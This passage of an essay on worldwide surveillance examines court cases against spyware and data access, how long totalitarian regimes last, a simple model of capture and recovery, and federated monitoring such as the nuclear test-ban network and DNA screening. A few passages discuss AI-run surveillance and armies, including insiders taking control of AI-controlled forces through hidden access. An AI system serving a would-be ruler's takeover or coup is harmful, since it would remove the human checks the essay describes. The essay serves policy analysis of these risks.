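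In January 2026 the High Court found that Saudi Arabia or its agents were responsible and awarded Al-Masarir just over £3 million, much of it for lost earnings. Collecting the money is a separate problem because British law generally protects a foreign state's property, including embassies and their bank accounts, unless the state uses it for business. Saudi Arabia has large investments in Britain, but companies or funds that are legally separate from the state hold many of them.

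The ruling has value even if Al-Masarir is never paid, because an independent judge examined the evidence and named the government responsible. Citizen Lab and Amnesty can rarely identify the government with certainty. Al-Masarir could bring the case because he lived in London. A satirist living in Riyadh could not have sued the Saudi state in England for what it did to his phone in Saudi Arabia.

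### Britain's order to Apple

Governments also use their influence over companies to obtain data, and another government may object. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way to read backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups so that even Apple cannot read them. The order covered users worldwide, and British law barred Apple from revealing it. *The Washington Post* reported the order in February. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain rather than weaken it, and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret.

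American politicians from both parties protested. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, asked lawyers whether the order broke an agreement that lets each country's authorities request data directly from the other's companies. Britain would lose much more than the United States if that agreement ended, since British authorities made over 20,000 requests in its first two years and American authorities made 63.

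In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, this time only for British users' data. At the start of 2026 Apple still did not offer the feature in Britain, and the dispute over British users was unresolved.

American pressure seems to have protected everyone except people in Britain, whose government made the demand. Even so, a British official could not secretly access the backups of a journalist in Kenya or a lawyer in Brazil, because Apple had its headquarters in the United States, which Britain could not command.

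### Limits of foreign courts

Most of these cases protected people with a connection to the court's own country. American constitutional protection against searches generally does not cover foreigners abroad, and Section 702 targets them. EU law also has a gap, because its treaties leave national security to each member state. The Court of Justice therefore has less power over what French or German agencies collect directly than over what American agencies do with European data. American officials have long complained about this double standard, with some justification.

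Some courts have gone further. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, in a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against 46 European countries, decided that two men living outside Britain could complain about British interception of their messages. But both courts were restraining agencies already within their jurisdiction.

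Courts are also slow compared with an agency that can change its methods in a day.

| Case | From complaint or claim to decision | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| *Schrems I* | 2 years and 4 months | Companies went on sending data under Safe Harbour |
| *Schrems II* | 4 years and 7 months | Privacy Shield came into force and operated for four years |
| WhatsApp v. NSO | 6 years to the injunction | NSO built another way to attack WhatsApp users and used it after the lawsuit began |
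| Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia | About 6 years | Al-Masarir largely stopped making his satirical videos |
| Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom | Nearly 8 years | Britain replaced the law he and the other applicants had challenged |

Safe Harbour operated for about 15 years and Privacy Shield for four. Companies therefore sent data for roughly 19 of the 20 years before *Schrems II* under arrangements that the Court of Justice eventually found unlawful, and nobody could retrieve the data that American agencies had already copied.

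### Intelligence shared between allies

A court that restrains its own country's agencies may achieve little if they can get the same information from an ally. Britain and the United States share intercepted communications extensively with each other and with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If each country's law protects mainly its own residents, an agency could avoid its own country's limits by asking a partner to monitor those residents.

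After Snowden's disclosures, rights groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications at the European Court of Human Rights. In its May 2021 ruling in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the court accepted bulk interception in principle but found that Britain's system violated the right to privacy for three reasons. A government minister, rather than someone independent, approved the warrants. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use. Analysts could also search for a particular person without prior internal approval.

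The court was more lenient about intelligence from partners. By 12 votes to 5, it found no violation in how Britain requested and received intercepted material from foreign agencies. It said a country must have clear legal rules for making such requests, must not use the requests to get around its own law, and must have independent supervision of what it does with the material. The majority thought Britain met these conditions.

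The judges could examine how Britain handled the data it received, but they had no authority over how the NSA had collected it. An American court could in theory review the collection, but a British target would have trouble getting a hearing there. As a result, there may be no court that can judge the whole operation. As more agencies pool their data, fewer countries have judges who are independent of the arrangement and officials who have not benefited from it. If national systems gradually merged into one, outside courts could lose most of their influence well before anyone announced a world authority.

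### A world court for surveillance

A world court could remove several of these weaknesses. It could give the Salvadoran journalists the same right to a hearing as WhatsApp. It would not have to recognise state immunity, and it could follow a case from first interception to final use of the data. It could also order the agency to delete a file, whereas the Court of Justice can only threaten to stop the supply of European data.

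Many national courts restrain their own governments without help from abroad, so a world court could be useful even with no other court to support it. Governments obey national courts partly because officials are used to doing so, and partly because newspapers and opposition parties would make defiance politically damaging. Rulers who expect to lose office one day also benefit from a court that will protect them afterwards. But when a government has captured its courts, its victims can still turn to foreign ones. There would be no foreign court to turn to if a world court were captured, so it would have to be much more independent than a national court.

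Appointments are the most obvious weakness. The International Court of Justice has 15 judges with nine-year terms, and the United Nations elects five every three years. Anyone who controlled those elections would choose ten of the 15 judges within six years. If the judges instead served single 15-year terms and one seat came open each year, gaining a majority would take about eight years. That would help against a temporary majority but not against a regime that expects to last for generations. To guard against such a regime, several bodies outside the central authority's control would have to choose the judges.

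The authority could also leave seats on the court empty. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, so it has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Like the American privacy board, it stopped working without anyone formally abolishing it. A world court's rules should keep judges in office until their successors arrive, or let another body fill a vacancy after a deadline.

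States can also put pressure on a court through its funding. In 2017 Russia stopped paying its share of the budget of the Council of Europe, the organisation that runs the European Court of Human Rights, after losing its voting rights over the annexation of Crimea. It resumed payment in 2019, once it had the rights back. The other members covered the gap, but a court with only one funder would have no one else to cover it. An endowment, or a fixed share of several regions' taxes, would be safer than an annual grant from the authority the court judges.

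Enforcement is the hardest problem. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Governments can also act together to weaken a court. After the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of farms, the region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and later decided that individuals should no longer be able to bring cases.

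When the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, European regulators and companies could carry out the ruling without American permission. If a court ruled against a single global regime, the officials who ran the databases, froze bank accounts and commanded the police would all work for the losing party. A world court would need staff in many places who were legally bound to obey it over the central authority and able to cut off data or money themselves. A proposal should specify who these staff are, who pays them, and who could dismiss them for carrying out a judgment that the authority had ignored.

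## Rival states and how long oppressive regimes last

Foreign courts, researchers and journalists mostly act against particular abuses and leave the offending government in power. Rival states can bring down the government itself, either by defeating it in war or by setting an example that persuades its people and officials to give up on it. If oppressive regimes have usually ended in these ways, a world regime that became oppressive could last much longer than any national one, because it would have no rivals.

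### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control almost every part of life, could rule the whole world for centuries. His argument has four steps:

1. *The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last.* Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies after less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.
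2. *Where no foreign army intervened, the successors changed course.* They had lost faith in the founders' methods. A regime that wants to last must therefore hand power to people as committed as its founders were.
3. *Freer rivals make that difficult.* To avoid falling dangerously behind them, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and what they learn weakens their commitment.
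4. *A world government would have no rivals.* It could isolate its future leaders without falling behind anyone.

Caplan calls the third step the "totalitarian dilemma" in his 2005 preview of the chapter for Econlib, an economics website. New technology might also help a regime escape it. Somin mentions longer lives for rulers and tests that screen their successors for loyalty in his essay for the Cato Institute.

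In a later Econlib post, Caplan repeats the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, the estimate implies about a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that such a regime begins. He also warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for creating a world government, and that unification might then be the greater threat.

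In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says it thinks the risk is much lower, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. That reason does not count directly against Caplan's figure, which is for a regime lasting a thousand years rather than forever.

A more serious weakness is that Caplan generalises from very few regimes. North Korea does not fit the pattern well. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and twice passed power from father to son, although a much richer and freer South Korea is next door. Caplan explains this in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6* by saying that nobody invades a nuclear power. But North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006, so Chinese protection and a sealed border probably explain more of the regime's survival before then.

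An unfree rival can also end an oppressive regime. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting that defeated Nazi Germany, and communist Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. Military defeat requires only a rival with its own army and a reason to use it, but the loss of faith that Caplan describes in his second and third steps requires a rival where people visibly live better.

### A world without rivals or remote places

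Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured it, he writes, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better alternative. Today a country that tries a better way of governing can show others that it works. Somin thinks, for example, that democracy in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged its spread in Latin America in the 1980s and 1990s.

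Large empires of the past also left people some freedom because their rulers could not attend to everything. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". An emperor had to rely on local agents, who carried out his orders imperfectly, and opponents could regroup in places he rarely thought about. Buterin argues that modern transport removed much of the protection that distance gave, and that AI could remove the protection that came from rulers' limited attention. A regime with enough surveillance might then stay in power forever.

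Automation could greatly reduce the staff needed for surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or about one for every 180. A world security service with the same ratio would need about 45 million employees. Buterin points out that in 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, which is at least 200,000 customers per employee. At that ratio, 40,000 people could run a service that watched everyone on earth, though the regime would still need millions of officers or robots to make arrests.

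Buterin's argument also applies to national dictatorships. If AI removes the remote corners inside each country, a regime's opponents will be able to regroup only in foreign countries, and losing those countries would matter more than it would have in the past.

### West German television and visitors

East Germany offers an unusually good test of whether a free neighbour weakens an oppressive government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which showed them a richer and freer country in their own language. Many scholars assumed that these broadcasts undermined the regime.

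Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found the opposite. They used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, that an East German institute ran in the last winter before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires and put them in a sealed urn. They reported how attached they felt to East Germany, how far they believed in Marxism-Leninism, and how far the way the country's leaders used power matched their own views.

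A simple comparison between viewers and non-viewers could mislead, because people who disliked the regime might have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller got around this by using geography. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, where 64% of respondents never watched West German television. In the other seven districts the figure was 2%. The basic calculation divides the difference in support by the difference in viewing:

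effect = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) / (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

The result measures the effect on people who watched only because they could receive the signal. It is reliable if Dresden differed from the other districts in no other way that affected support. In the 1946 elections, before television, people in Dresden had voted much like those elsewhere.

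After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that West German television raised agreement with the three statements by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, which they describe as an 11 to 15% increase in support. They think the main reason was that West German films and shows made a dull life more bearable. Viewers were more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

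Applications to emigrate show the same pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had 6.0 a year from 1985 to 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties that had at least partial reception. Local party leaders in Weissenberg asked the state to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish, reporting that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications. Those leaders had an obvious reason to exaggerate. East Berlin, where reception was excellent, had the second-highest application rate of the eight districts, so television was not the only influence.

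Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern tested whether West German television spread protest during East Germany's crisis, which it might have done even if it satisfied viewers in quiet times. They compared counties with and without reception, taking account of more than 20 social and economic differences, and found no effect on the likelihood of protest. *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (Good Authority, 2015) describes the study, which covered 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) reports that an earlier article by Kern reached a similar conclusion. A study of the 1953 uprising also found no sign that Western radio had spread it. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff think friends and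 other social ties probably mattered more.

Comparisons between counties cannot show how much protest there would have been if nobody in East Germany had received Western television, because news could spread from one county to another. Someone who saw a demonstration on the news could telephone a cousin in Dresden. Television also seems to have mattered at particular moments. According to Buhl's *Window to the West*, East Berliners began going to the Wall on 9 November 1989 after West German evening news interpreted the government's confusing new travel rules. In the weeks before, Western reports had also helped viewers notice when their own state television was misleading them about the emigration crisis. *Sometimes less is more* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) uses weekly approval surveys to show that viewers who could detect the censorship disapproved of it.

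Meeting West Germans in person seems to have weakened support for the East German regime more than watching West German television did. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit, with an even simpler procedure for some districts near the border. Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it. Those inside had 13.5% more visitors. They also had 25% more days of protest in 1989, and their vote for the former Communist party in March 1990 was 9.6% lower. The two groups had voted and protested alike before the policy, and both could receive West German television. The effect on protest is large for a modest difference in visits, although that difference had 17 years to build up.

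Even brief contact with a rival state may have lasting effects. At the end of the Second World War, Western troops held 40% of what became East Germany, then handed it to the Soviet Union within two months. Martínez, Jessen and Xu found in *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2023) that these areas had more protest in 1953 than areas the Soviet army had held from the start.

These findings support part of Caplan's argument. Contact with people from a freer country can weaken belief in a regime, but entertainment from that country can help the regime by distracting people. A captured world government could supply the entertainment itself and would have no visitors from outside. How much longer such a government would last is unknown, because these studies all compare places within a country that had a free neighbour throughout.

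### How rivalry can strengthen oppressive regimes

Rivalry also gives governments reasons to spy on their own people. In 1956, during the Cold War, the FBI began a secret programme to disrupt the American Communist Party, and later used similar methods against civil rights groups. The bureau justified wiretapping Martin Luther King by citing an adviser's alleged communist links. Deudney pointed out that a world government would lack that excuse.

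Great powers often support friendly dictators too. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 4*, Caplan describes how the Soviet Union promoted totalitarian revolutions while the United States backed traditional authoritarian governments against them. Soviet troops crushed the 1953 uprising in East Germany, so its government survived even though its people had a free neighbour.

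Governments can buy surveillance equipment more easily when suppliers compete. In Pakistan, for example, Geedge replaced Sandvine as the supplier. An agreement among Western countries to stop exporting this equipment has limited value while a rival bloc is willing to sell it.

Rivalry also produces some of the weapons that worldwide monitoring is supposed to control. Bostrom notes that nuclear states had 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and that getting rid of most of them could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. States built these arsenals mainly out of fear of one another, a reason a world government would not have.

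George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* presents the extreme version of this argument. Three totalitarian superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight a permanent war that none of them can win. The war uses up goods that might make people's lives easier, and it keeps people afraid of foreigners. In Orwell's words, the three states "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". Caplan doubts that poverty helps such regimes, but agrees in his commentary for Econlib that fear of vicious external enemies keeps them in power.

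The world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has three rival states, but none offers refuge from oppression. Their governments are nearly identical, so a citizen of Oceania who met a Eurasian would learn that foreigners were human but would not discover a better way to live. This suggests that dividing the world among several authorities is not enough to prevent lasting tyranny, because rivalry between states protects nobody if they all watch their people in the same way and return each other's fugitives.

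Surveillance could make rivalry between states more dangerous. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better surveillance could help states verify arms agreements, but he thinks it equally plausible that it would increase conflict overall unless there were a reliable way to settle disputes. If every government built its own High-tech Panopticon, the result could therefore be worse wars as well as domestic oppression.

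### A model of capture and recovery

A simple calculation can bring these arguments together. Suppose that a world government starts out free and has a chance *h* of capture each year. The chance that somebody captures it at least once within *n* years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If *h* is 1%, the chance of capture over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Somin uses the same example in his Cato Institute essay but gives 37%, which is the chance of avoiding capture for the whole century. The mistake makes his argument look weaker than it is. A 37% chance of capture over a century would require a yearly chance of about 0.46%.

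Somin's 1% figure is only an illustration, and it covers any kind of dictatorship, which is presumably more likely than a totalitarian one. He guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

Capture does not have to be permanent. Let *r* be the chance each year that a captured government recovers its freedom, so that recovery takes 1/r years on average. In the long run, captures and recoveries must balance. If π is the share of time that the government spends under capture, then

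(1 − π)h = πr, and so π = h/(h + r)

The table's 1% yearly chance of capture and its recovery times are illustrative, although 40 years is about how long East Germany existed.

| Average time to recover | Chance of being under capture after 100 years | Long-run share of time under capture |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 28% | 29% |
| 1,000 years | 61% | 91% |
| Never recovers | 63% | 100% |

The long-run share of time spent under capture depends only on the ratio of *h* to *r*. If the loss of rivals made recovery take 1,000 years instead of 40, a world government's yearly risk of capture would have to be 25 times lower than a national government's, 0.04% instead of 1%, to keep that share the same. Good elections and strong courts might reduce the risk that much, but nobody has shown that they would.

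The formula can also include the harm rivalry does. Suppose that wars and foreign threats double the yearly chance of capture to 2%, while rivals keep the average recovery time at 40 years. The share of time under capture would be 44%, well above 29% but less than half of 91%. With these numbers, rivalry would have to increase the chance of capture 25-fold to cancel its benefit for recovery. If recovery without rivals took only 80 years, doubling the chance of capture would be enough.

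Having several governments can also make it less likely that everyone lives under a captured government at the same time. If three equally large blocs each had a 1% yearly chance of capture and an average recovery time of 40 years, an average of 29% of the world's people would live under a captured government, the same share as under a single government with those rates. But if the blocs were captured and recovered independently, all three would be under capture only about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one would be free to take in refugees, publish leaks and put pressure on the others. Orwell's superstates are not independent in this way because each helps to keep the others as they are.

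Real rates would change over time. A regime might be easiest to remove in its first few years, before it had promoted loyal officials and disarmed its opponents. The ruler's death could provide another opportunity decades later. The model also treats every captured government as equally bad, although a corrupt one-party state is much less terrible than Stalin's Soviet Union.

### Recovery from within

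Under a world regime, *r* would depend entirely on the regime's own people. It would not necessarily be zero, because foreign pressure has never been the only cause of reform.

Factions can change a regime when its leaders fear one another. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors arrested the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and later had him shot. They also ended mass terror, partly because it had endangered people like themselves. Leaders of a world regime could have the same motive even if they had never seen a freer country.

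Strikes can force rulers to negotiate because they need workers. Poland's government banned the Solidarity trade union after imposing martial law in December 1981. New strikes in 1988 helped bring the government into talks with the union's leaders, and partly free elections followed in June 1989.

Secession, as when the Soviet republics became separate countries in 1991, would do most to restore the protections that people now have. A region that broke away from a world regime would immediately give everyone else a possible refuge and an example of a different government. The central authority would therefore have a strong reason to crush the first attempt, and the rebels would have no foreign ally to supply them.

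All three depend on rulers needing other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even dictators now rely on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon them. If AI systems that obeyed the ruler did this work, the ruler could manage with far fewer supporters.

Human officers have changed the outcome at decisive moments. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, let the crowd through without his superiors' permission. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. An automated border post or army would have had no officers to make these decisions, and it would have refused such orders only if its designers had built it to.

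AI could weaken factions and strikes in other ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better surveillance and lie detection to help authoritarian governments identify dissenters, who could include officials only beginning to have doubts. They also warn that if machines do most of the work, most income could go to the owners of capital and land. Workers the economy no longer needs cannot achieve much by striking.

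Automation might also make a regime's leaders less secure. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI-controlled armies could make coups more likely, because a hacker or an insider with hidden access could take control of the whole force. But a successful plotter would inherit the same army and surveillance system, so the coup might replace one oppressive ruler with another. In the model, only a coup that restored freedom would count as recovery.

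Technology can also help a regime's opponents. 80,000 Hours notes that mobile phones make it easier to organise against a totalitarian regime, and that lie detectors could help people trust one another. Both would be hard to use this way under Bostrom's freedom tags, and the authorities would probably control who had a lie detector.

Automation could do great harm without making revolt impossible. If the yearly chance of capture is 1%, lengthening the average recovery time from 40 years to 200 would raise the long-run share of time under capture from 29% to 67%.

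## Worldwide monitoring that keeps independent checks

Monitoring can cover every country without creating a world government that someone might capture and hold for centuries. Under *federated monitoring*, independent bodies run the system, so someone who captured one would not control the rest.

Anyone designing such a system has five choices to make:

1. *What to monitor.* A system can watch materials and machines, such as uranium and DNA synthesisers, or it can watch people. Records about machines are much less useful for persecuting a dissident.
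2. *Who collects the data.* If each country runs the sensors on its own territory, it can cut off a centre that misuses the data. It can also switch the sensors off to hide something.
3. *Who sees the raw data.* When many governments have the original recordings, the centre can't easily invent or suppress an event. If the recordings show people, sharing them gives every one of those governments the means to persecute.
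4. *Who may act.* The people who detect something suspicious don't also need the power to raid, arrest or punish.
5. *Who may withdraw.* Operators who could lose members have a reason to behave well, but a government planning to cheat can also leave.

### The nuclear test-ban network

The network that monitors the world for nuclear explosions is the fullest working example of federated monitoring. It was set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the network. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

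CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* shows a planned network of 337 facilities in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number that had passed technical certification by the end of 2025.

| Facility | Planned | Certified | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | 50 | 45 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic station | 120 | 110 | The same, as a supplement to the primary stations |
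| Hydroacoustic station | 11 | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound station | 60 | 54 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide station | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Radionuclide laboratory | 16 | 14 | Radioactive substances in samples from the stations |

Local operators look after the stations and send the readings to a data centre in Vienna, where software and analysts pick out possible explosions. The centre gives every signatory both its analysis and the raw data. Governments can re-examine an event at their own national data centres, as *Putting the CTBT into practice* explains. If officials in Vienna deleted a signal, a seismologist in Brazil or Japan could find it in the original recordings. Many poorer countries have lacked the equipment or staff for this work, so since 2022 the CTBTO has helped 17 of them set up or revive a national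 centre.

Member states judge whether an event was a bomb test, and CTBTO's account of North Korea's first test describes this as their "prerogative". The staff in Vienna do not accuse anyone of testing. Someone who took control of the data centre would therefore gain no power to convict or punish a country.

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, and the network detected every test. During the October 2006 test, the network was only about 60% complete and the explosion was small, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Governments had an automatic estimate of its time, place and size in less than two hours, and a version reviewed by analysts two days after the test. After two weeks, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, picked up traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

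In 2013, 94 seismic stations registered North Korea's third nuclear test, and member states had the data before North Korea announced the test, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Stations in Japan and Russia later detected radioactive xenon, but this kind of confirmation is possible only if gas escapes from the test site. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* notes that there was no public record of any release after the 2009 test.

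Russia has shown how a host country can interfere with monitoring. In August 2019, an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia killed at least five people and released radiation. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data. Stations in other countries kept working, and the gap itself drew attention. A network in which neighbouring countries' sensors overlap can withstand such interference much better than one that relies on a single set of cameras in each country.

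### The dispute over Lop Nur

An American accusation against China tested the network in 2026. On 6 February a senior State Department official said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, and American officials placed the test at the Lop Nur site. China called the charge groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, so both governments had an interest in whether the charge was believed.

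CTBTO (2026) replied that its stations had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller, so the data could not show what had caused them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* describes a search of geological databases that found no seismic event at the site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, re-examined the day's recordings by comparing their waveforms.

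Because of independent checks, nobody had to rely on Washington's or Beijing's account of what had happened, but the checks did not settle the matter. The United States says China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites an estimate by the US National Academies that a cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne test could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect muffled tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blasts*).

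Inspectors on the ground might have found out more. The treaty lets them search a suspected site if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, and the council must decide within four days. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (2026). No real inspection can happen yet, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

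The world therefore has a working system for detecting nuclear tests but no agreed right to follow up what it detects. The system still has some use. States have tested on ten occasions since 1996, after more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, though the end of the Cold War must explain some of the fall. The restraint may not last. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

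### Mutual inspections in Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina solved the problem of access by inspecting each other. In the 1970s and 1980s both had enrichment programmes that international inspectors could not check. In July 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. The inspectors are specialists with a national interest in noticing anything odd.

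In 2024 the agency carried out 112 inspections and 61 checks of whether plants matched their declared designs, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It had about 100 inspectors to cover 76 facilities, and found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement.

Two governments that inspect only each other could agree to hide something from everyone else. To guard against this, the IAEA applies its own full safeguards in both countries, as NTI notes, in addition to the neighbours' close checks on each other.

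The arrangement may also depend on very good relations between the two countries. One interviewee quoted by the news agency IPS thinks that is why it works well. Both countries had replaced military governments with civilian ones several years before they set up the inspection agency. Mutual inspection probably deepened a trust that already existed, so the arrangement is weaker evidence about what rivals such as the United States and China would accept.

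### The discovery of illegal CFC-11 emissions

Independent scientists can also catch cheating that a treaty's own reporting system misses. The Montreal Protocol required every member to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. Governments report their own production, and their reports showed almost none. But laboratories in several countries had been measuring the gas in the air for decades as part of their research.

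The measurements work as a kind of bookkeeping. If B is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and sunlight destroys it after an average of τ years, then

emissions = yearly change in B + B/τ

With no emissions, B would shrink by B/τ every year. If it shrinks by less, somebody is still releasing the gas. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

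Locating the source required monitoring stations closer to it. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind often blows from China. Their 2019 paper, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had persuaded Chinese foam makers to admit they were using the gas. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

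China could not have stopped this discovery, because the stations were in other countries and did not need permission under the treaty to operate. But large parts of the world had no station near enough to trace emissions, so scientists could attribute 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China but could not locate the rest. The first paper also came six years after the increase began, a delay that is tolerable for protecting the ozone layer but far too long for stopping a pandemic. A laboratory growing a pathogen gives off no plume that stations in the next country could measure, so biological monitoring would have to start with suppliers and equipment.

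### Screening without reading the data

Monitoring suppliers means looking at their customers' or, which can be sensitive. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a general way to limit what the watchers learn. The system would work only while several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the facts needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed where possible. He sees no fundamental barrier to building a system like this that is effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to manage it in practice.

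DNA screening offers a small working example. Ordinary screening exposes two secrets. The customer's order may contain an unpublished invention, and a full list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a Swiss foundation, hides both. Carsten Baum and colleagues describe it in *A System Capable of Verifiably and Privately Screening Global DNA Synthesis* (2024). In simplified form it works like this:

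1. The supplier's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long, and converts each piece into a number, x.
2. It picks a random number r, computes xʳ, and sends only that to a group of key servers. Each server holds part of a secret key, k.
3. The servers together raise the number to the power k and return xʳᵏ. They never learn x.
4. The supplier's software removes r, which leaves xᵏ. This is a fingerprint of the piece that nobody could have made without the servers.
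5. The software looks for the fingerprint in a database of fingerprints of dangerous sequences, made with the same key. A match stops the order until somebody has checked it.

The calculation uses a form of arithmetic in which powers are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA ordered from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. A benchtop synthesiser could run the same check before printing anything, but screening covers only the suppliers and machine makers that use it.

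Encryption cannot show whether the list was compiled honestly. Whoever controls the list could add a harmless sequence, for instance to obstruct a competitor's vaccine, and the supplier would see only another fingerprint. The same technique would serve censorship if the list contained forbidden texts or faces.

In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos for known images of child abuse before they reached its servers. It promised to match photos only against fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. Critics replied that governments would press Apple to search for other images, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A worldwide system would need several bodies with the right to read the list of what it searches for and reject additions.

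### Access that needs several keyholders

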